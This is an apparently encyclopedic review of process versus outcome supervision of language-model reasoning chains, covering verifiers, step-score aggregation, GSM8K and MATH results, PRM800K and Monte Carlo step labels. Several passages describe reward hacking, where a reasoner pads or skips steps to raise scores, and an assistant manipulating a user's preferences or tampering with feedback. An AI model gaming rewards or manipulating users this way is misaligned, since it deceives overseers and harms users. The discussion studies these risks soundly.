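# Process supervision of language-model reasoning chains

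## Reasoning chains and the ways to supervise them

Process supervision means judging or guiding a language model's written reasoning one step at a time, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Both developed around multi-step mathematics problems, where one early mistake can make every later step wrong and an answer key makes success easy to measure. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since applied the step-by-step approach to programming, robotics and software agents. Mathematics remains the usual testing ground.

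### How a model writes out its reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats, so the same question can produce different solutions on different runs. Because the model is trained to predict likely text, it can give a false statement a high probability if the statement resembles what usually comes next.

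Take a short problem. A seller sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? A model could put out "72" at once, or it could first write:

1. In April she sells 48 clips.
2. In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips.
3. Altogether she sells 48 + 24 = 72 clips.

A reasoning chain, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. The model that writes it is called the reasoner. The chain helps because every token already written becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can use an intermediate result in later steps once it has written it down. The effect was large even in early models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), one model's accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when it had to answer without written steps.

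A step is one unit of the chain that a judge can assess separately, usually a sentence or a line. Where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line as a step, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits the text at blank lines. Other researchers merge neighbouring steps or use the model's own confidence to choose where to cut. A long step may contain both a sound inference and a bad one, which then share a single verdict, while very short steps require many more verdicts.

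### Three ways a chain can fail

The simplest failure is a wrong step. For example, a reasoner might double where it should halve and write "In May she sells 48 × 2 = 96 clips", then "Altogether she sells 48 + 96 = 144 clips". The second line makes the answer wrong. The third line is harder to classify, since 48 + 96 is 144. Uesato and colleagues settled such cases by asking annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the reasoner would have to undo to reach the solution. They labelled that step and every step after it incorrect.

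A chain can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. If the reasoner writes "48 ÷ 2 = 26" and then "48 + 26 = 72", the two errors cancel out and the final answer matches the answer key. Uesato and colleagues measured this with the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. If four out of 100 such solutions contain a wrong step, the trace error is 4 percent, regardless of how many other solutions had wrong answers. They reported it separately from the ordinary error rate because a bad derivation behind a right answer is harder to filter out than a wrong answer. Such a derivation can also mislead a pupil who reads the solution.

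Finally, a chain can omit a step, as in "In April she sells 48 clips. Altogether she sells 72 clips." Both sentences are true, but the total depends on the 24 clips sold in May, which the chain leaves out. Models learn to skip steps partly from human writing, which omits what readers can supply. The gap is harmless in a problem this small, but in a long derivation it hides any error in the missing step, and readers can't tell whether the model worked out the missing quantity or just produced a familiar-looking total.

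### What each kind of supervision can see

The table applies both kinds of supervision to the clip problem.

| Chain | Outcome label | Process labels, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 48, then 24, then 72 | right | right, right, right |
| 48, then 96, then 144 | wrong | right, wrong, wrong |
| 48, then 26, then 72 | right | right, wrong, wrong |
| 48, then 72 | right | right, then a matter of definition |

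Process supervision catches the chain with the cancelling errors, which outcome supervision passes. The omitted step is hard for both methods to handle because there is no line to mark. A judge who checks only whether each statement is true will accept "72". *VersaPRM* (2025) also requires each step to be logical and to follow from the steps before it, so a judge applying that standard could object to the jump to 72.

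When the final answer is wrong, an outcome label shows only that the solution contains an error, while a process label also shows where the error is. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a problem of credit assignment, because a model trained on outcome labels has to learn which part of a failed solution caused the failure. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so labeling one as wrong adds little information.

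Outcome labels are cheaper than step labels, and this difference in cost shaped much of the later research. A program can compare final answers with an answer key thousands of times for almost no money, whereas judging a step requires understanding it, which takes a person or another model.

There is also a safety argument for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues point out that it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, while outcome supervision rewards any method that produces the result, including methods nobody would approve of. But approving each line of the written chain does little if the model reached its answer through reasoning that the chain leaves out.

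Process supervision can take forms other than marks. Uesato and colleagues counted training on human-written solutions as process-based, because the model learns to reproduce the steps as well as the answer. Text can also guide a model while it writes its reasoning. For instance, a rationale model writes out the unstated reason for the next step.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a model that judges the reasoner's work. Cobbe and colleagues trained one that takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. Many papers call verifiers reward models. An automatic answer checker, by contrast, compares an output with a known result or runs tests on code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that checkers give precise feedback but need problems with reference solutions, and that most give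 only a pass or fail at the end. A learned verifier can score solutions to problems that have no reference answer, but its scores may be wrong.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. The usual training method is the same for both. Write y = 1 for a right label and y = 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss

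−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

With natural logarithms, the loss on something labelled right is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. A PRM's total loss is the sum of the losses on all the steps.

ORMs and PRMs differ in the labels they are trained on. An ORM can also give a score at every step, as the one in Uesato and colleagues' experiments did. That ORM was trained on the final verdict copied onto every line, so every step in the chain 48, 26, 72 would be labeled right because the final answer is right.

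Many verifiers output a numerical score directly. A generative verifier first writes out its reasoning about the solution and then gives a verdict, which usually takes more computing time.

### From step scores to one solution score

A PRM scores each step, but comparing two solutions requires a single number for each. Three common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or take the last. These rules can rank the solutions differently. Here are invented scores for two solutions to the same problem, one with five steps and one with three.

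| | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.70, 0.97 | |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.67 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.97 | B |

The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Lightman and colleagues used it for that reason, but they acknowledge that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. For example, ten steps scored 0.90 each give a product of 0.35, although no single step looks doubtful.

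Using the minimum step score avoids this. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) defends it as a "weakest link" rule, since one error is enough to invalidate a proof. But the minimum does not reflect how many low-scoring steps there are, so a solution whose lowest step score is 0.70 is rated the same whether one step has that score or five do.

Using only the last step's score makes sense when the scores estimate future success. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM proper, which scores whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Many so-called PRMs are trained on value labels. Their last score already takes the whole chain into account, so multiplying all the scores would count the same risk several times. This fits the result in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), where the last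 score worked best for a verifier trained on estimates of future success, even though earlier work had favoured the minimum. The same reasoning applies to labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which record whether all the steps so far are right. No rule for combining scores is best in general, and a reported score is hard to interpret unless we know what the labels measured.

### Three uses of a verifier

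In best-of-N, the reasoner writes N solutions to one problem and the system keeps the one a verifier ranks highest. The standard alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, so it needs no verifier.

Suppose five attempts at the clip problem give 144 three times, with verifier scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and 72 twice, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. Majority voting returns 144, while best-of-5 returns 72. Uesato and colleagues used a hybrid, weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer and here returns 72, by 1.65 to 1.05. If the verifier wrongly gave the first 144 solution 0.95 instead of 0.40, best-of-5 would switch to 144, but the weighted vote would still return 72, by 1.65 to 1.60.

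That misjudgement becomes more likely as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond about 400 samples. Voting needs final answers that a program can match, which rules out proofs and essays. Neither method can return a correct answer that the reasoner never generated.

A system can also use the verifier while the reasoner is still writing. The reasoner proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best and continues from there. In the clip problem, this could discard "48 × 2 = 96" before any later line depended on it. More elaborate searches keep several partial solutions at once. All these methods need a verifier that can score unfinished work, and a mistaken low score can discard a partial solution that would have led to the right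 answer.

Unlike both of these uses, reinforcement learning changes the reasoner itself. The reasoner writes solutions, an answer checker, ORM or PRM assigns them rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the reasoner to make text with high rewards more probable. Uesato and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. With the ORM, they sampled 96 full solutions per problem and kept the best one. With the PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for each step and kept the best one. They then trained the reasoner to imitate what they had kept.

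Verifier errors matter more in training than in ranking finished solutions, because training can make the reasoner produce the text that the verifier overrates. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A scoring rule that is harmless for ranking can therefore be harmful in training. For example, if the reward were the sum of the step scores, the reasoner could raise it by padding its chain with safe remarks such as "April comes before May". If the reward were the product, extra steps would tend to lower it, and the reasoner could gain by leaving some out.

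### GSM8K and MATH

Two test sets recur throughout this research. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Many papers report results on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for testing.

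Current frontier models have largely solved GSM8K and MATH. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five models with scores between 98.2 and 99.2 percent on MATH-500, too close together to rank reliably, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a historical baseline. Developers have largely moved on to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MATH-500 score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. A 2023 result of 78 percent on MATH can still help to compare methods within the same experiment, but it is outdated as a measure of what models can do in December 2026.

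## From answer checks to human judgements of each step, 2021 to 2023

### A verifier trained on final answers

In 2021 researchers usually improved a language model's mathematics by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on GSM8K with models from the GPT-3 family, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Accuracy rose only slowly as model size increased. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model.

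They therefore added a verifier and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a reasoner on the training problems, going through them twice.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model, normally the same size as the reasoner, to predict those labels.

This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them. At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions to each problem. The researchers deliberately stopped fine-tuning the reasoner early. With more passes through the data, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 attempts grew more alike, so fewer problems had a correct solution for the verifier to find.

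With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60 percent, compared with 55 percent for its system. On small datasets, the verifier gave no benefit, probably because it memorised the answers to the training problems before it learned general features of good reasoning.

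The 10^16 estimate applied only to fine-tuning on GSM8K's own solutions, and it turned out to be a poor forecast. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 80.1 percent from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on problems and solutions written by a larger model, and used a verifier to choose among its attempts.

It was less clear what the 2021 verifier had learned to look for. Cobbe and colleagues compared a version that scored only the finished solution with one that gave a score after every token. Scoring every token is harder, since the verifier has to predict success from a partial solution, yet that version ended up more accurate. They suggested that scoring every token pushed the model to judge the reasoning throughout and not just memorise answers. But they also found that a small verifier with a large reasoner worked better than a large verifier with a small reasoner,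 and took this as a sign that the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues.

Some of the labels were also false positives, because the solution reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In one hand-picked example, the verifier still gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation. A single example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what DeepMind found a year later.

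### The safety argument for supervising process

Cobbe and colleagues wanted more right answers, but Stuhlmüller and Byun had a different reason to care about the reasoning itself. They worked at Ought, a research organisation studying how AI could help with scientific literature reviews. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to trust a system. A developer can measure its results and adjust it until they are good, or understand why each part does the right job. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

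Their example for AI was whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. People can demonstrate or check each of these tasks today, even if it would take years to find out whether the advice was good.

They drew two arguments from this, one of them about usefulness. Results are quick to collect for tasks such as keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in a short conversation, but slow or impossible to collect for long-range forecasting, government policy or AI safety research. If developers can only train on results, AI will get better at the first group of tasks and lag on the second.

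The other argument concerns gaming. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train on a substitute measure, and such measures "don't fully distinguish 'things seem good' from 'things are good'". A sufficiently capable system could score well by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, if that were easier than doing the job. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, developers train an assistant to maximise a user's total reported satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could raise its score by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the nudge. Developers could also penalise manipulation, but only where someone can detect it.

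Proponents acknowledged several of the weak points in their case. Ought called outcome-based training an "attractor" because once a developer can measure overall success, training all the parts together will almost always improve it, and the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. This had happened in both computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could include an evaluator that rejects any change that blurs a part's role. But removing the evaluator would improve the system's score, so the safeguard lasts only as long as developers are willing to accept a lower one.

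Process supervision also requires people to know what a good process looks like. Uesato and colleagues point to computer chip design, where developers can train a system on measures such as power consumption and chip area, but judging its individual decisions would take detailed expert knowledge.

The argument is also harder to apply to language models than to Ought's systems. In a system built from separate modules, people can check the steps that produce the result. A single model that writes out a reasoning chain does much of its computation inside the network, and Uesato and colleagues warned that the written steps may not represent that computation.

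### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model, and varied both how they trained the model and how they chose among the 96 solutions it wrote for each problem.

One reasoner learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which gave it hundreds of tokens of guidance per problem. Another learned through reinforcement learning on final answers. Given five worked examples, this model sampled solutions to the training problems and was trained on those with right answers, and the cycle was repeated. Apart from the five examples, it learned only from final answers, which are one to four tokens long.

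With majority voting and no verifier, the two reasoners got almost the same share of answers wrong, 22.3 percent for the one trained on human solutions and 23.5 percent for the one trained on final answers. Their trace errors, the share of right answers reached through wrong steps, differed more, at 11.4 and 19.8 percent. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The second reasoner correctly computed six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled this to reach the right answer, 12 masks in two days.

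The researchers then trained verifiers. Training the outcome reward model (ORM) required only sampled solutions and the answer key. Training the process reward model (PRM) required human annotators, who saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first major mistake, which determined the label of every step. They labelled 9,856 steps across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of a limited budget, the researchers chose only problems that the reasoner's majority vote had got wrong.

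Finding suitable annotators was hard. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test, which required them to locate the mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later dropped the work of four of the 21, about a fifth of the training labels, because it disagreed too often with other annotators' work. They also tried asking annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but could not explain the task precisely enough.

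Because they had so few step labels, the researchers built the PRM by fine-tuning the trained ORM on the human labels rather than training from scratch. The experiment therefore compares an ORM with the same kind of ORM plus a small amount of step supervision.

The table shows the main results. Systems listed with a verifier used weighted voting. The ranges in brackets show the effect of disagreement between annotators.

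| How the reasoner was trained | How the solution was chosen | Trace error, % | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | majority voting | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | majority voting | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
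| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Adding a verifier cut final-answer error by 7 or 8 percentage points, while replacing the outcome reward model (ORM) with the process reward model (PRM) changed it by less than one point. Anyone who cared only about final answers could therefore use the cheaper outcome labels and get about the same accuracy.

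Uesato and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning directly on final answers always left trace error high, at 12.4 percent or more, but their table supports a narrower claim. The 12.4 percent figure comes from a reasoner that had seen almost no human-written steps, and even that reasoner's method improved to 5.5 percent when the researchers rewarded high ORM scores instead of right answers. A reasoner that first imitated human solutions, then went through reinforcement learning on final answers, and finally had an ORM choose among its solutions reached 3.7 percent, as low as the process-based systems.

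Systems with low trace error also had verifier scores that were more useful for deciding when not to answer. One such system combined a PRM with a reasoner trained on human solutions. When it declined the 30 percent of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. The reduction was only about threefold with the reasoner trained on final answers alone.

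### Why a verifier trained on answers could judge steps

Using the ORM to choose solutions unexpectedly cut the trace error of the reasoner trained on human solutions from 11.4 to 4.4 percent, even though the ORM's training labels did not directly distinguish good from bad reasoning behind a right answer.

Uesato and colleagues found that, on 162 solutions it had not trained on, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77 percent of the time. They attribute this to the model finding it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare it with the solution's. Judging steps is accurate enough to fit the training labels because, on these problems, bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

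Some of this agreement may have a simpler cause. In the clip problem, the chain 48, 96, 144 has a wrong final answer, so the outcome label is "wrong" on all three lines. But a verifier given only "In April she sells 48 clips" has no evidence that the next line will double the number instead of halving it. If it scores the first line as correct, it contradicts the outcome label and matches the human one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at the last step. At that step the two labels differ only if a right answer follows a wrong step, and the ORM still agreed more often with the human label.

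The finding may also explain why rewarding ORM scores worked better than rewarding right answers, even though the ORM predicts right answers only approximately. An answer check gives full reward to the chain 48, 26, 72 from the clip problem. An ORM that has learned to recognise bad arithmetic gives it a lower score, so the reasoner receives something close to step-by-step feedback without human step labels.

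Uesato and colleagues did not expect this to hold everywhere. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome labels provide a good deal of information about the steps. But an ORM would learn to reward bad behaviour that improves the measured outcome, such as manipulation that raises reported satisfaction. Ought was most concerned about such cases, and GSM8K contains none.

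### How reliable the trace errors are

The ranges around the trace errors are wide because annotators often disagreed about whether a solution with a right answer contained a mistake. For each system, two annotators judged 200 such solutions. The lower end of each range counts a solution as wrong only if both annotators found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did. The main figure is the annotators' average. For the system with the lowest average, 3.4 percent, the lower end is zero because no solution was considered wrong by both annotators.

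The annotators gave the same verdict on 87 percent of solutions, which sounds high. But when most solutions are right, two people who nearly always answer "right" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The reported kappa was 0.34. With an observed agreement of p = 0.87, this implies a chance agreement of about 0.80, so the annotators' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. On the training data, where annotators had to locate the first mistake, kappa was 0.915, though the researchers measured it after removing the least consistent annotators. Uesato and colleagues attributed the difference to the solutions being judged, because a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be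 subtle or debatable. They printed five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as flawed despite a right answer, and disagreed with the marking of one, where the annotator had objected to a blank line.

Small differences in the table are therefore not meaningful. The gap between 3.4 and 3.8 percent, for example, is less than one solution in 200. The larger gaps are more credible than the overlapping ranges suggest, because counts should be compared under the same rule. When both annotators had to agree on an error, the best reasoner trained only on final answers had a trace error of 2.1 percent, against 0.5 percent for the one trained on PRM scores. When one annotator was enough, the figures were 22.8 and 7.1 percent. Under either rule, the reasoner trained only on final answers had three to four times the trace error of the other, although its true level could be anywhere from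 modest to severe.

### PRM800K and the test on competition problems

In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, including Cobbe and Kosaraju from the 2021 verifier project, published a larger study on the harder MATH dataset. They built their main models on a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences. They also collected about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as DeepMind had. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

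Annotators marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous. A neutral step might be technically valid but subtly misleading or a poor idea. The neutral label let the researchers decide at test time whether to count borderline steps as positive or negative.

Lightman and colleagues supervised the PRM only up to the first incorrect step of each solution. This avoids disputes about steps that follow correctly from an earlier error, but they had two other reasons. First, it makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, because the process label adds only the location of the first mistake. Second, it keeps the human effort similar for the two methods. When the answer can't be easily checked, a person can decide whether a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake, so recording its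 location takes little extra work.

They tested each verifier by best-of-N on MATH-500. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, the results were:

| Selection method | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2 |
| ORM | 72.4 |
| Majority voting | 69.6 |

The PRM performed best at every value of N, and its lead grew as N increased. A larger pool gives a verifier more chances to err, so the growing lead suggests that the PRM was less likely to score wrong solutions highly. Weighted voting, which had helped slightly in DeepMind's experiments, made no noticeable difference here.

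### Separating the labels from the data

The PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, so the 5.8-point gap between them does not by itself show that step labels are better. Most of the PRM's training solutions came from a search for difficult cases. As the annotators worked, the researchers kept retraining the PRM and sent the annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. Unless the answer checker had made a mistake, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so human labels for them were likely to be useful for training it.

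A dataset built this way contains far too many wrong answers to train an ORM well, so the researchers trained the ORM on 100 ordinary samples per problem. This training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and shared no solutions with it. Training the ORM on a mixture of PRM800K solutions and ordinary samples did not help. Each verifier was the best the researchers could make, but the PRM's advantage could have come from the kind of label, the choice of solutions or both.

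To separate these causes they needed matched data, meaning that the rival verifiers train on the same solutions. Paying people to label enough solutions for many such experiments would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM in place of human annotators. They took much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power, sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

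- by the large PRM's verdict on each step,
- by the large PRM's verdict on the solution as a whole,
- by checking the final answer.

Verifiers trained on the step verdicts were best at choosing solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on the large PRM's overall verdicts came second and those trained on answer checks came last, with clear gaps between the groups. The second group, like the last, had only one label per solution, but its labels avoided most of the false positives that come from right answers with bad reasoning. The gap between these two groups therefore measures the harm from those false positives, and the gap between the first and second measures the value of knowing where a solution goes wrong.

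Lightman and colleagues thought the middle group represented outcome supervision more fairly, since false positives may be unusually common in MATH, but they left readers to decide. Which group is the better representative depends on the question being asked. In practice, a developer with an answer key and no step verifier would do outcome supervision by checking answers.

The experiment is limited because its labels came from a model that makes mistakes and had itself learned from human step labels. It also compares equal numbers of solutions rather than equal labelling budgets, so it does not show which kind of label works better for the same money.

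### Choosing which solutions to label

The researchers used the same simulation to measure the benefit of active learning, which here meant carefully choosing which solutions to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. From these they selected a training set in which 80 percent were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20 percent were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. They labelled this set with the large PRM and trained a new verifier on it.

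"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated, from the slopes of fitted trend lines, that using active learning to choose which solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. If that figure held for human annotators, fewer than 40 percent of the labels would be enough to train an equally good verifier. The gain seemed to shrink for the largest set, 200 solutions per problem, probably because the set was a fifth of the available pool, so the selection could no longer be very strict.

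The estimate does not account for the repeated retraining of the selecting model that OpenAI's researchers did while collecting PRM800K. When they imitated this retraining in the simulation, training became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting verifiers were no better. They still expected retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

### Recent exam questions

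MATH problems had been public for two years, so Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on 234 questions from recent exams, which were less likely to have appeared in the training data. The questions came from three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and two mathematics competitions, the AMC 10 and 12. Each method chose among 100 solutions to each question.

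| Exam | Questions | PRM, % | ORM, % | Majority voting, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM came first on all four, including two exams outside mathematics. The ORM did worse than voting on the AP exams, but on the competition problems it did far better than voting and came within about four points of the PRM. When the reasoner usually gets a problem right, the most common answer is hard to beat, and a poor verifier can only make the selection worse. When it usually gets a problem wrong, the right answer is often in the minority, and only a verifier can pick it out. The samples are small, though, and the PRM's lead over voting in calculus amounts to three questions.

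### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision gave similar final answers, while OpenAI found process supervision clearly better. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision gave results similar to those from a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as more of it was used. DeepMind's PRM had learned from 1,560 human-labelled solutions and its ORM from 96 samples for every training problem, so their similar results fit that trend. DeepMind's PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, which made the two likely to make similar judgements.

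Problem difficulty probably contributed too. GSM8K solutions have few steps and the reasoner often gets them right, so most sampled solutions give an ORM examples of correct work. MATH solutions are longer and fail more often, which makes outcome labels less informative. OpenAI also used a stronger base model, but its small models showed the same advantage, so the stronger model alone does not explain the result.

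The disagreement is also smaller than it appears, because DeepMind and OpenAI used "process supervision" to mean different things. DeepMind's comparison of 22.3 with 23.5 percent was between a reasoner trained on human-written solutions and one trained on its own solutions with right answers, with no verifier involved. OpenAI compared only verifiers and never varied the supervision of its reasoner. The closest match in DeepMind's results is the comparison of a PRM with an ORM for the same reasoner, where final-answer error was 14.1 percent with the PRM and 14.8 percent with the ORM. The difference is in the same direction as OpenAI's result but is too small to count as support.

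The two studies also measured different things. DeepMind had people check the steps behind correct answers and found its largest effects there. OpenAI graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so its result does not show how many of the 78.2 percent with correct answers also had correct reasoning. Together, the studies support process supervision for both better answers and better reasoning, but neither shows in a single experiment that a large set of human step labels improves both.

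### What the experiments left untested

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and presents people's endorsement of those steps as a safety benefit. In the experiments, however, Lightman and colleagues kept the reasoner fixed and used the PRM only to pick among its finished solutions, leaving reinforcement learning to later work. Because the reasoner never trained on the PRM's scores, it could not learn to exploit them. DeepMind did train reasoners on verifier scores, but with expert iteration and only for up to five rounds. How well a PRM would work under heavier training remained an open question until researchers took up step rewards in earnest from 2024.

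Developers may avoid a safer method if it makes their models less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. The announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, describes the tax as negative, "at least in the math domain", because the method expected to be safer also performed better. A reader there objected that the experiments measured only capability and that the link to safety was an analogy. The objection is fair, since a better score on MATH removes one reason not to use process supervision but does not show that a model supervised in this way is less likely to manipulate people or tamper with its feedback. DeepMind's trace error comes closer to a safety measure because it counts faults that an answer check misses, but those faults were bad arithmetic and muddled sentences. Neither group tested whether the written steps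 matched the computation that produced the answer.

The cost of human labelling was the more immediate obstacle. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would bring the same improvement as various techniques that need less of it. On one mathematics benchmark, they estimated that adding a verifier trained on final answers improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, though each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Process-based feedback improved on such a verifier by the equivalent of roughly another eightfold increase, using about 0.001 percent of the original training compute and no additional compute per answer. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and they left out human labour, which is the main expense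 in labelling steps. DeepMind had turned away 70 of its 91 candidate annotators, and PRM800K required people to work through 75,000 solutions. Researchers soon began looking for ways to produce the labels automatically.

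## Step labels estimated from sampled continuations, 2023 to 2025

### Step labels from an answer key

An answer key is easy to use, but it can only be used to check finished solutions. In late 2023 researchers found a way to use an answer key to label individual steps. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and counted how many completions reached the known answer. The solution is probably sound up to that step if most completions reach the answer, and has probably already gone wrong if none do.

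Researchers call a label estimated from sampled continuations a Monte Carlo step label, after the usual name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. The model that writes the continuations is called the completer, and it may or may not be the reasoner that wrote the original solution. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) applied the method to mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed it independently at about the same time in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*.

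*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and gives two ways to turn this into a label. If the completer writes N continuations from a step and c of them reach the known answer, then

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c > 0, and 0 if c = 0.

This example adds a price of 3 dollars a clip to the clip problem, and the task is to find how much money the seller takes in. The right answer is 216 dollars. The four-step solution below contains one error, and the counts, for N = 8, are invented.

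| Step | Continuations that reach 216 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In April she sells 48 clips. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. Altogether she sells 48 + 24 = 62 clips. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. She takes 62 × 3 = 186 dollars. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

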